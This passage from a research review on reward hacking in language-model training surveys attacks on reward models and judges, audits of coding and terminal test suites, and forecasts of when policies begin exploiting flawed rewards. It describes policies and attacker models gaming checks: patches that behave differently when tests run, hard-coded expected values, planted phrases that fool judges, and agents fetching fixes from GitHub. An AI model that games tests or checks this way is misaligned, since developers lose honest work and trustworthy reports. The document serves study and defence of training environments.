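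Testing the corrected reward on a fixed set of answers may not reveal this problem. Suppose that, after a correction for length, a reward model gives short answers the same high score whether they are careful or overconfident, and gives long answers a low score. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of equally scored answers by the same factor. The trained policy therefore gives mostly careful answers if 90% of the starting policy's short answers were careful, and mostly overconfident ones if 90% were overconfident. The reward model's scores on the test answers are the same in both cases.

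Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which the same correction to the same reward has four different outcomes: it succeeds, succeeds with a side effect, replaces one bias with another, or goes too far. No measurement on a fixed test set, even one that uses the true reward, can distinguish these outcomes.

They also prove that a developer would have enough evidence after optimising one policy for the original reward and another for the corrected one, then comparing the true quality of their answers and how much each answer shows of every other unwanted feature. Selecting the best of many sampled answers can replace training and takes less compute. The comparison only covers features the developer has listed. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the necessary evidence.

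When Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to different prompts, one of those corrections reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But the comparison that matters in training is between answers to the same prompt, and there all four of the newer reward models penalised length after the correction. In three of them, the penalty was stronger than the model's original bias for or against length.

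### From a flaw to reward hacking

A successful attack proves that a reward has a flaw, but a policy in training may never reach it. Lamparth and colleagues used the same Skywork reward model that gave gibberish such high scores. Their policy trained on it for 600 steps with a KL penalty and no length penalty, and didn't lose accuracy, so it evidently didn't start writing gibberish. Zhang and colleagues trained their attackers without a KL penalty and in a way that took them outside ordinary language.

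Bukharin and colleagues made a similar comparison on a single reward model. They trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. Only about 8% of its answers counted as successful attacks, compared with nearly all of Adv-RM's. Most of the ordinary policy's answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

Some of the flaws that attacks uncover do matter in training, though. Adding Adv-RM's examples to the preference data let policies train for two to three times as long. A developer could try to identify the dangerous flaws by calculating how probable each bad answer is under the starting policy, as Kwa and colleagues did for the sequence they found by swapping tokens. A low probability doesn't rule out danger, because training can move toward a high-scoring answer gradually. In the one gibberish attack that Zhang and colleagues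 tracked from the start, about 1% of responses outscored the reference answers before training, and all responses did by the end.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the search may just have been poor. On the reward model that Bukharin and colleagues used for the comparison with an ordinary policy, replacing words with synonyms and rewriting answers in another style never produced an answer that scored above average on the target and far below average on the reference. Adv-RM produced one for every test prompt. Someone who tried only random tokens on the Skywork model would have concluded that it reliably rejects gibberish.

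## Attacking test suites and other programmed rewards

Attacks on reward models can often find a flaw through gradual improvement, because an answer that scores slightly higher may be a step towards one that scores much higher. When a program decides whether an answer passes or fails, there are usually no intermediate scores to follow. Suppose a coding task asks for a function that sorts any list, and the tests try it on three lists. A correct function scores 1, and so does a function that returns stored answers for those three lists. As with rule-checked mathematics answers, the reward drops equally steeply around both functions. Rewarding the share of tests passed would only split the single drop into three smaller ones.

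The gradient of such a reward is zero or undefined everywhere, and its sharpness around an answer mainly reflects how close the answer is to the nearest step. It is more useful to ask which wrong solutions pass and whether a policy will write them.

### Why an error rate isn't enough

The simplest summary of a checker is how often it makes mistakes. If it accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds the average for a wrong one by

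J = 1 − a − b

With a at 0.2 and b at 0.1, J is 0.7. According to *Rate or Fate* (2026), errors mostly just slow training if J is positive. If J is zero or negative, more training either achieves nothing or makes the policy worse.

That analysis treats errors as random, but a program usually repeats its errors. A wrong solution that passes once will normally pass every time, so a policy can learn to produce it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. In one run the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and in another any answer containing "python".

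*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, reports a final accuracy of 85.6% with the exact checker. Accuracy was 64.3% for the policy that learned to write "Certainly", which it put in front of mostly correct working. The policy that learned to write "python" produced imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy was 0.6%.

A checker that accepts more wrong answers can do less harm, so a developer who compares checkers by error rate may choose the worse one. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off below its normal value when the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer. When the accepted errors were lopsided, accuracy could collapse, even though the checker accepted fewer wrong answers.

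### Rules for hand-written rewards

If the reward is a short formula, a developer can sometimes find the bad solutions by arithmetic. *goodhart*, by audieleon, is an open-source tool that applies 44 rules to a description of the reward and the training settings. Suppose reaching a goal adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts up to 500 steps. An agent that wanders for the whole episode without finding the goal loses 5. It would lose less by dying early, and the tool warns about this. In its built-in example of the boat race CoastRunners, the tool calculates that circling earns 800 points and finishing earns only 100.

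This comes close to reward-only analysis, but the warnings depend on what the developer enters. For example, the developer has to know that the targets reappear to get the CoastRunners warning. Developers can also mark which rewards are intentional, which gives the tool information about the true goal. Machine-checked proofs support 24 of the rules, but they can't establish that the developer's description is complete.

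audieleon lists several kinds of failure that the tool can't detect:

- exploits of errors in a physics simulator
- policies that learn the wrong goal from a reward that was correct in training
- exploitation of learned reward models
- terms missing from the reward
- changes in the opponent when a policy trains against itself
- problems that appear only when a whole episode's results are combined into one score

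For these, the tool can only print a hint when the settings resemble a known case.

### Attacking coding tasks

A test suite is harder to analyse by rule because it might accept endless different programs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used language models to attack the tests instead. The main experiment used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each task has a bug report, a set of tests and a reference fix. Any flaws in these tests were accidental, unlike the loophole planted in SimHack.

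The attacker received the bug report, the tests that a fix should make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It then wrote up to three patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Some of these patches might fix the bug anyway, so Rajan compared every passing patch with the reference fix. If the text differed, another language model wrote a script to run the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counted as an exploit if it passed the tests but gave a different result from the reference fix on at least one input. A task counted as hackable if at least one of its patches was an exploit.

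Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of them it had only reproduced the reference fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4% of the total. One exploit changed the program's behaviour only when it detected that particular tests were running. Another returned the value a test expected, whatever data it received.

A bug can have several valid fixes, so a patch that behaves differently may still be correct. The rate drops to 8.2% when counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report.

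The rate also varied widely with the attacker. The table gives averages over three runs for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a single run for Sonnet 4.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only inputs in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Repeating an attack can also uncover more hackable tasks. The three runs of Sonnet 5.5 with part of the fix found 28, 29 and 28, but 35 different tasks in total. The last row is the most realistic in one respect, because a policy in training wouldn't normally see the reference fix. But the prompt told these attackers to cheat, and a policy would have to discover cheating for itself.

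Checking exploits against the reference fix was especially important when the attacker hadn't seen the fix, because 31% of the passing patches then matched it apart from trivial differences. Without the check, an audit would have counted these correct solutions as evidence of bad tests.

Even carefully repaired tests can be hackable. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, another set of coding tasks, spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. It had two attempts at each task, one with only the information a normal agent gets and one with the tests as well.

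Attacks can also miss a loose test. Rajan corrupted the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks, for example by rescaling them, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One accepted a map with all its values multiplied by 1.34, and another accepted a table missing the main answers. None of the attacks had exploited these five graders. Corrupting a correct output is the nearest equivalent here to measuring the width of a plateau, but it requires a correct output to start from.

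### Wrong fixes that tests had rewarded

Rajan examined training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, to see whether tests had rewarded wrong fixes when no one was deliberately attacking them. The model's developers had fine-tuned it only on records of an agent's work in which the final patch passed the tests. The tests therefore acted as a reward, although this was not reinforcement learning.

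Of 873 patches that Rajan ran alongside the correct fix, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on an input described in the bug report. A language model reviewed these and classified 60 (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes. One patch detected the random numbers generated by the tests' fixed seeds and returned answers from a table. Another removed security checks from a login system.

The 6.9% figure depends on which model reviewed the patches, and no person labelled them. A second model agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong and marked another 32 as wrong, so the rate is 6.4% counting only patches both models marked wrong and 10.5% counting patches either model did.

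This rate isn't directly comparable with the 57.8% of tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack, because it counts patches rather than tasks and the tasks differ. DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, allows a closer comparison. Attacks succeeded on 9 of its 112 tasks, and Rajan wrote a new test for each. On the other 103 tasks, Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models (0.9%) were wrong. These 12 came from eight tasks, so ordinary attempts had exposed weaknesses that the attacks missed.

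### Repairing the tests

Adding a test that rejects the exploit is the obvious repair, but training on a faulty test would penalize correct solutions. When Rajan had a language model write tests to reject exploits, 65 of the 105 that ran to a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some had simple programming mistakes, and others required the opposite of what the documentation specified.

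A language-model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. In one experiment, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. A later version of the procedure counted a repair only if the reference fix passed the new test and the wrong patch failed it. This version produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-agent-LM data, which included the original 60.

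### Terminal tasks and stronger checkers

Tasks that an agent performs through a command line have similar weaknesses. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 such tasks from five benchmarks. Three language models that could not see the checker's code tried to pass each task without solving it. Another model judged whether each attempt that passed was a hack or a legitimate solution.

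The audit found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, it found them in 47 of 89 tasks. Zeng and colleagues checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no false alarms. The overall rate's similarity to Sonnet 4's 22.4% on the coding tasks means little, because the tasks, the attackers and the definition of an exploit were all different.

Many tasks had several independent exploits. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names. Others started a dummy process, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Blocking one of these exploits would leave the others available.

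Zeng and colleagues automated repeated rounds of attack and repair. Their system first moves the checker to a separate sandbox, so the agent can't tamper with it. One copy of a model then gets full access to the checker's code and looks for an exploit. Another copy repairs the flaw. The system keeps a repair only if known legitimate solutions still pass and a fresh attempt can still solve the task.

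They used GPT-5.6-Luna to harden 102 terminal tasks and then tested the hardened tasks against stronger models. The table gives success rates per attempt for one of these models, Claude Opus 5.

| Type of attempt | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate solution | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Attack without seeing the checker's code | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Attack after reading the checker's code | 99.3% | 63.1% |

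After hardening, an attacker that could read the code succeeded about five times as often as one that couldn't. A developer who kept the code secret and tested only with attackers that couldn't read it might think the tasks were fairly safe. The checks on repairs were also necessary, because without them the success rate for legitimate solutions fell to 71.2%. Zeng and colleagues did not train a policy on the hardened tasks, so it is unclear how much hardening would reduce hacking in training.

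### What training found after the audits

A small controlled experiment suggests that audits can predict where training will reward wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used short Python exercises, each with about three ordinary tests and a larger set of about 105. For the audit, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the starting policy before training, took those that passed the ordinary tests, and measured the share that failed the larger set.

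During training on the ordinary tests, the worse an exercise had looked in the audit, the more of its rewarded programs generally failed the larger set (rank correlation 0.80). Among exercises that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% for the rest. The audit used the starting policy and a better set of tests, so it was not a reward-only analysis.

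The same audit would have predicted the damage poorly. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the ordinary tests than with the larger set, but the resulting policies' accuracy on new exercises differed by only 0.20 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set didn't grow during training. Part of the explanation is that only about half of these programs were actually wrong, and the rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests.

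The errors also had little in common. For the exercise with the largest persistent problem, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so unlike in the "python" case, there was no single trick for training to reinforce. Zhang trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for only 400 steps, and larger models or longer runs might find such a trick.

Much larger runs have combined audits before training with monitoring during it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes one such run. Xiaomi's engineers first removed leftover copies of solutions from the coding environments and restricted network access. They then repeatedly ran an agent that looked for hacks and fixed what it found, until it could no longer find an exploit in any environment. The agent found many exploits that the engineers hadn't seen in earlier training.

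During training, a grading model compared attempts at the same coding task and gave zero reward to any attempt that it confirmed had used a leaked or external solution. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout, but this figure leaves out any hacks the grader missed. The low rate also can't be credited to the grader's checks alone, because the zero reward discouraged hacking. In separate runs without the grader, Xiaomi found that policies increasingly suppressed errors and relaxed validation to pass tests, neither of which requires a leaked solution.

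In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine cooperating agents in 147 environments. They had audited the environments beforehand but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Many of these fixed crashes or grading mistakes, so 305 is not a count of reward hacks. But 60 environments had revealed some form of the reference answer to the agents, most often in feedback or error messages.

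Some of the other flaws would have been easy to find in advance. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format. Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score. Zarov and colleagues found that a large cluster of identical scores usually meant the environment rewarded a constant answer. They recommend checking that trivial programs score about zero, which a developer can do before training.

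Other hacks would have been much harder to foresee. One task asked agents to write a C compiler, and to catch stored answers, the grader used copies of the public test programs with only the names and spacing changed. One agent built a table of answers that ignored names and spacing, so the table matched all 518 altered programs. The agent scored 1,247 points, while the best honest score was 289.

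Blocking one exploit could also lead agents to another. After Zarov and colleagues removed future versions of the code from one set of tasks, agents downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 audited attempts. Those attempts scored an average of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many kinds of flaw were first found in the agents' attempts.

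They also trained on the MiMo coding tasks. In 519 of the 2,698 tasks, the solution was still on a branch of the code inside the sandbox. Xiaomi says it removed later versions of the code from every task before its own training, so the public copies may differ from the ones it used. Either way, a developer who reuses audited tasks needs to audit the copies too.

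## Reward-model scores compared with the policies they train

Developers often judge a reward model by a single number, such as its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, and expect a higher-scoring model to produce a better policy. Several groups have tested this by training policies on many different reward models.

### The overoptimisation curve

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements would have cost too much for so many runs, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model, in place of the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement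 learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

As optimisation continued, the gold score typically rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, these formulas fit the gain in gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

Here α mostly reflects the early gain, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the score later. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, since the divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the d at which it occurs.

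Larger proxies had a smaller β, and β changed smoothly enough with size to estimate the peak for proxies of different sizes. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs hardly beat chance, whatever their size. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence.

Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it using results for up to 1,000 answers, then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, and its predictions were still accurate. This was a real forecast, but it extended a curve whose beginning they had already measured with the gold model, and it did not use the proxy's shape.

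Their results gave weak support to the idea that two proxies with the same loss on held-out preference pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If so, a developer could judge a reward model by its held-out loss alone, which takes little compute to measure.

### Errors that do no harm

An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that a constant error, like the shaping bonus on a language model's answers, is harmless. Errors cause a decline when they are larger for the answers that optimisation favours.

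*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists four possible curves for the true reward: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In a made-up example where every answer is either good, with a true reward of 1, or worthless, with a true reward of 0, the curve depends on where the good answers fall in the proxy's ranking of the starting policy's answers. The table gives the average true reward of best-of-n for different placements of the good answers.

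| Good answers | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole top half | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The top half, except the top 1% | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the top 0.01% | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy scores can be identical in all three rows, so reward-only analysis can't tell these cases apart.

In the last row, the true reward rises, falls and rises again. This contradicts a theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the true reward changes direction at most once. As printed, the theorem covers best-of-n with any bounded true reward. It does hold for best-of-n if the average true reward at a given proxy score changes direction at most once as that score increases. Without a condition like that, a developer who finds a peak can't be sure it is the highest one.

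The proxy can also rise while the true reward stays the same. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi also argues that how far a policy moves doesn't determine how badly it will hack a proxy, since even a large change may lead to answers that the proxy scores correctly.

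### Accuracy on test pairs

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which a reward model gives the better answer the higher score. In one simple case, it would reveal everything a developer needs to know. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, suppose that the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. A fixed share s of every gain in proxy reward is then real. They calculate the relation between s and accuracy numerically, but it simplifies to

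accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√s)/π

About a tenth of the gain is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%. The true reward would never fall, however far optimisation went.

To see how well accuracy works in practice, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated how much of the possible gain a policy achieved:

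(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

Here J is the return under the model used as the true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised for the proxy, and π\* is a policy optimised directly for the true reward.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, because proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. During best-of-n optimisation, the true score hardly fell when one reward model acted as the true reward, but it fell noticeably with nearly every proxy when another did. Independent noise can't explain those falls. Even these correlations may be higher than a developer should expect, since the ten models differed only in how many labels were wrong.

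Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test pairs compared one of the best answers with a middling one. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. A likely reason is that PPO optimises more aggressively, so the policy soon writes answers near the top of the range, where the proxy's mistakes matter most. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.64 to as much as 0.69.

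### When the reward model and the policy don't match

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested accuracy on reward models that differed in more ways. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores about 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding when each model picked its highest-scoring answer out of 16.

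The results changed when they used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. Each policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training with PPO.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones built on Tulu | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
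| Two built on Tulu, with different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models. Among the nine in the first row, though, a gap of almost 19 points in benchmark score had no visible effect on the policies. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score of the nine.

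The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among finished answers, but they barely improved the policy. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, so differences in later training were enough to cause this failure. Weakening the KL penalty didn't solve the problem. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model's family, which may partly explain the result. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

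These results are better evidence of the quality a policy can reach than of reward hacking. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would look as good as one that reached the same peak and stayed there. The nine equally successful reward models might still differ greatly in how long a policy can safely train on them.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a more specialised benchmark. It compares pairs of answers that are both of high general quality, but only one of which meets a particular user's stated needs. The best reward model reached 75.94% in its strongest category. Ma and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate better with the results of both best-of-n and PPO than scores on earlier benchmarks do. They judged the resulting policies by the same kind of personal criteria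 they used to build the test pairs, so some of this advantage probably comes from matching the test to the goal. This matching is sensible, but it requires knowing the goal in some detail.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Accuracy also ignores the size of the differences between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why this matters for training. They define the reward variance of a policy on a prompt as the variance of the scores of its own answers, which equals

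½·E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

where y and y′ are two answers that the policy writes independently. If the variance is low, the reward model hardly distinguishes between the answers that the policy is likely to write.

Training reinforces an answer according to how far its score is from the average, so low variance means a small gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient can't grow quickly either, because the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too. The policy is on a flat part of its return surface and needs a long time to leave it. The time needed for any fixed gain in reward, proxy or true, is at least proportional to

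(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 is perfectly accurate in that it ranks them correctly, but the variance of its scores is 2,500 times smaller than that of the true reward. The minimum training time is then about 14 times as long as with the true reward.

Group-based training rescales the scores, which would solve the problem in this example. Rescaling doesn't help if the reward model gives different scores only to answers that the policy almost never writes. Nearly all the answers in a group then have the same score, so there is little for training to reinforce.

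A reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another. In the proof, two reward models each give a high score to only one answer, and these two answers are different but both good. A policy that sometimes writes the first answer learns quickly from the first reward model but can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second, and the reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes the second answer. This is another possible explanation for the poor results of the Llama-based reward models with a Tulu policy. These proofs assume exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer.

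Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model as the policy on six reward models, and used a stronger reward model as the true reward. Five of the six differed in how much of their preference data came from the policy's own answers. The sixth was the true reward with smaller gaps between its scores, so it was perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance.

| Property measured before training | Correlation with gain in true reward after one epoch |
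|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations partly reflect the design, since the sixth reward model combined perfect accuracy with the lowest variance, and six reward models are too few for precise estimates. Still, policies trained with the perfectly accurate model improved more slowly than those trained with less accurate ones, as the theory predicts. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

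That early advantage didn't last with longer training on a proxy, as the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Reward models that were accurate on other models' text but not on the policy's own answers tended to cause reward hacking. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. Reward variance helps to predict how fast a policy will learn, but accuracy on that policy's answers is a better guide to whether the true reward will improve.

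Razin and colleagues treat flatness as an obstacle, whereas Ackermann and colleagues use gradient regularisation to steer policies towards flat regions. The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of training. When a policy already scores well, flatness around it means that small changes do little harm, but an untrained policy in a flat region has almost nothing to learn from. A small gradient before training might delay hacking, but it would also delay legitimate improvement.

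### Proxies that fail with stronger policies

A measurement made with one policy may not hold for a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and varied the networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

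For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five cases, the fall was abrupt because policies above a certain size switched to different behaviour. In one traffic task, the policy controls cars joining a highway, and average speed is the proxy for short commutes, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' example. Small policies merge and slightly slow the cars behind them. Larger policies stop their cars before the merge so that the highway traffic never has to slow down. This raises the average speed but also lengthens the average commute, because the stopped cars don't get onto the highway, and a developer who tried the proxy on a small policy would not have seen the problem.

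Kinds of capability other than size could also lower the true reward. It fell with longer training in Riverraid and with finer control of acceleration in the traffic simulation, and it tended to fall with more frequent infection testing in the COVID-19 simulation. But when the Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger policies generally earned more points in the actual game too. Some of them found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

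Pan and colleagues tested whether the correlation between proxy and true reward would have warned of reward hacking. They calculated it for policies less than 1% of the way through training, and again for the trained policies with the highest proxy reward. The most highly correlated reward pairs showed no hacking, and the negatively correlated ones showed the most. But the correlation was usually strongly positive both times, even for some proxies that larger policies hacked, so a clearly positive correlation did not rule out hacking.

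Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is some evidence that larger language models don't automatically hack a reward model sooner. But the larger policy was only five times the size of the smaller one, and both were GPT-3 models, which are far weaker than current ones. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that their formulas may fail for policies that can.

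## Forecasts made before training and checked by training

The most direct way to test whether reward hacking is predictable is to write down a forecast, train a policy, and compare the forecast with the result. Two groups did this in late 2026. Lyu and colleagues forecast which flaw in an LLM judge a policy would exploit first. Deng and colleagues forecast how long a policy could train before it hacked in at least half of its answers. Neither forecast was based on measurements of the reward function's ridges, peaks or sharpness.

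### Exposure

Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply propensity by false-positive rate and call the result exposure. Their policy writes 256 answers per training step, so they usually express exposure as the number of accepted bad answers to expect in a step:

exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate

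They studied 14 patterns of bad answer, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", a fake system notice and random characters. To measure false-positive rates, they submitted one fixed string per pattern to each judge as the answer to 471 math problems. To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of the number generated in a full training run.

Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy originally wrote these patterns so rarely that its exposure couldn't have exceeded 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all of them. So they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with bad answers that contained the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these proportions across three starting policies so that every pattern had each proportion once. This separates the effect of propensity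 from the effect of the judge, which might otherwise be correlated, for example if judges accept a format that policies already tend to use.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps, with seven judges and no KL penalty. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues measured the share of test answers that followed the pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row, and they defined the onset as the first of those evaluations.

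### Which pattern came first

Policies exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs, and the pattern they exploited first had the highest exposure every time.

| Measured before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
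| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | – | 0.379 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pattern the policy exploited scores higher than a randomly chosen one it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The core runs exclude three judges, which Lyu and colleagues kept for a separate test, and the three control runs, which had no planted patterns.

False-positive rate alone is almost as good a predictor as exposure, measured by AUROC. A likely reason is that most patterns are easy to rule out, because a judge that never accepts a string can't reward it. Choosing among the patterns a judge does accept is harder, and picking the one with the highest false-positive rate was wrong half the time. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

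Predictions based on accuracy, which assumed that policies hack less accurate judges more, were worse than guessing. For example, one judge was a verifier that other researchers had made by fine-tuning another of the judges. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in only one. Ordinary answers almost never include a lone "{", so an accuracy test on them can't detect this flaw.

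The result also held for the three judges kept for the separate test. Policies exploited these judges in five of nine runs. The pattern they exploited first had the highest exposure in all five, and the highest false-positive rate in three. In the core runs, no policy had exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. That cut-off correctly predicted whether hacking would occur in eight of the nine new runs.

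### A higher false-positive rate that lost

In most of these runs, all 14 patterns competed at once and together made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues then ran a cleaner test with only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two components disagreed, and recorded their forecasts before training.

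In one run, the judge accepted a bare assertion that theorems could prove the answer correct on 90% of problems. It accepted a claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer on only 61%. Someone who audited just the judge would have expected the policy to exploit the first. But the starting policy wrote the theorem claim in 0.59% of its answers and the algorithm claim in 2.13%, so the exposures were

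theorem claim: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4

algorithm claim: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3

The policy exploited the algorithm claim first, at step 60.

Lyu and colleagues also forecast the onset, using a curve fitted to the main runs:

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

Onset is therefore almost inversely proportional to exposure. You would expect this if hacking takes off after a roughly fixed number of accepted bad answers, since doubling the rate at which they accumulate would halve the time needed to reach that number. For the algorithm claim, the formula gives an onset at step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153.

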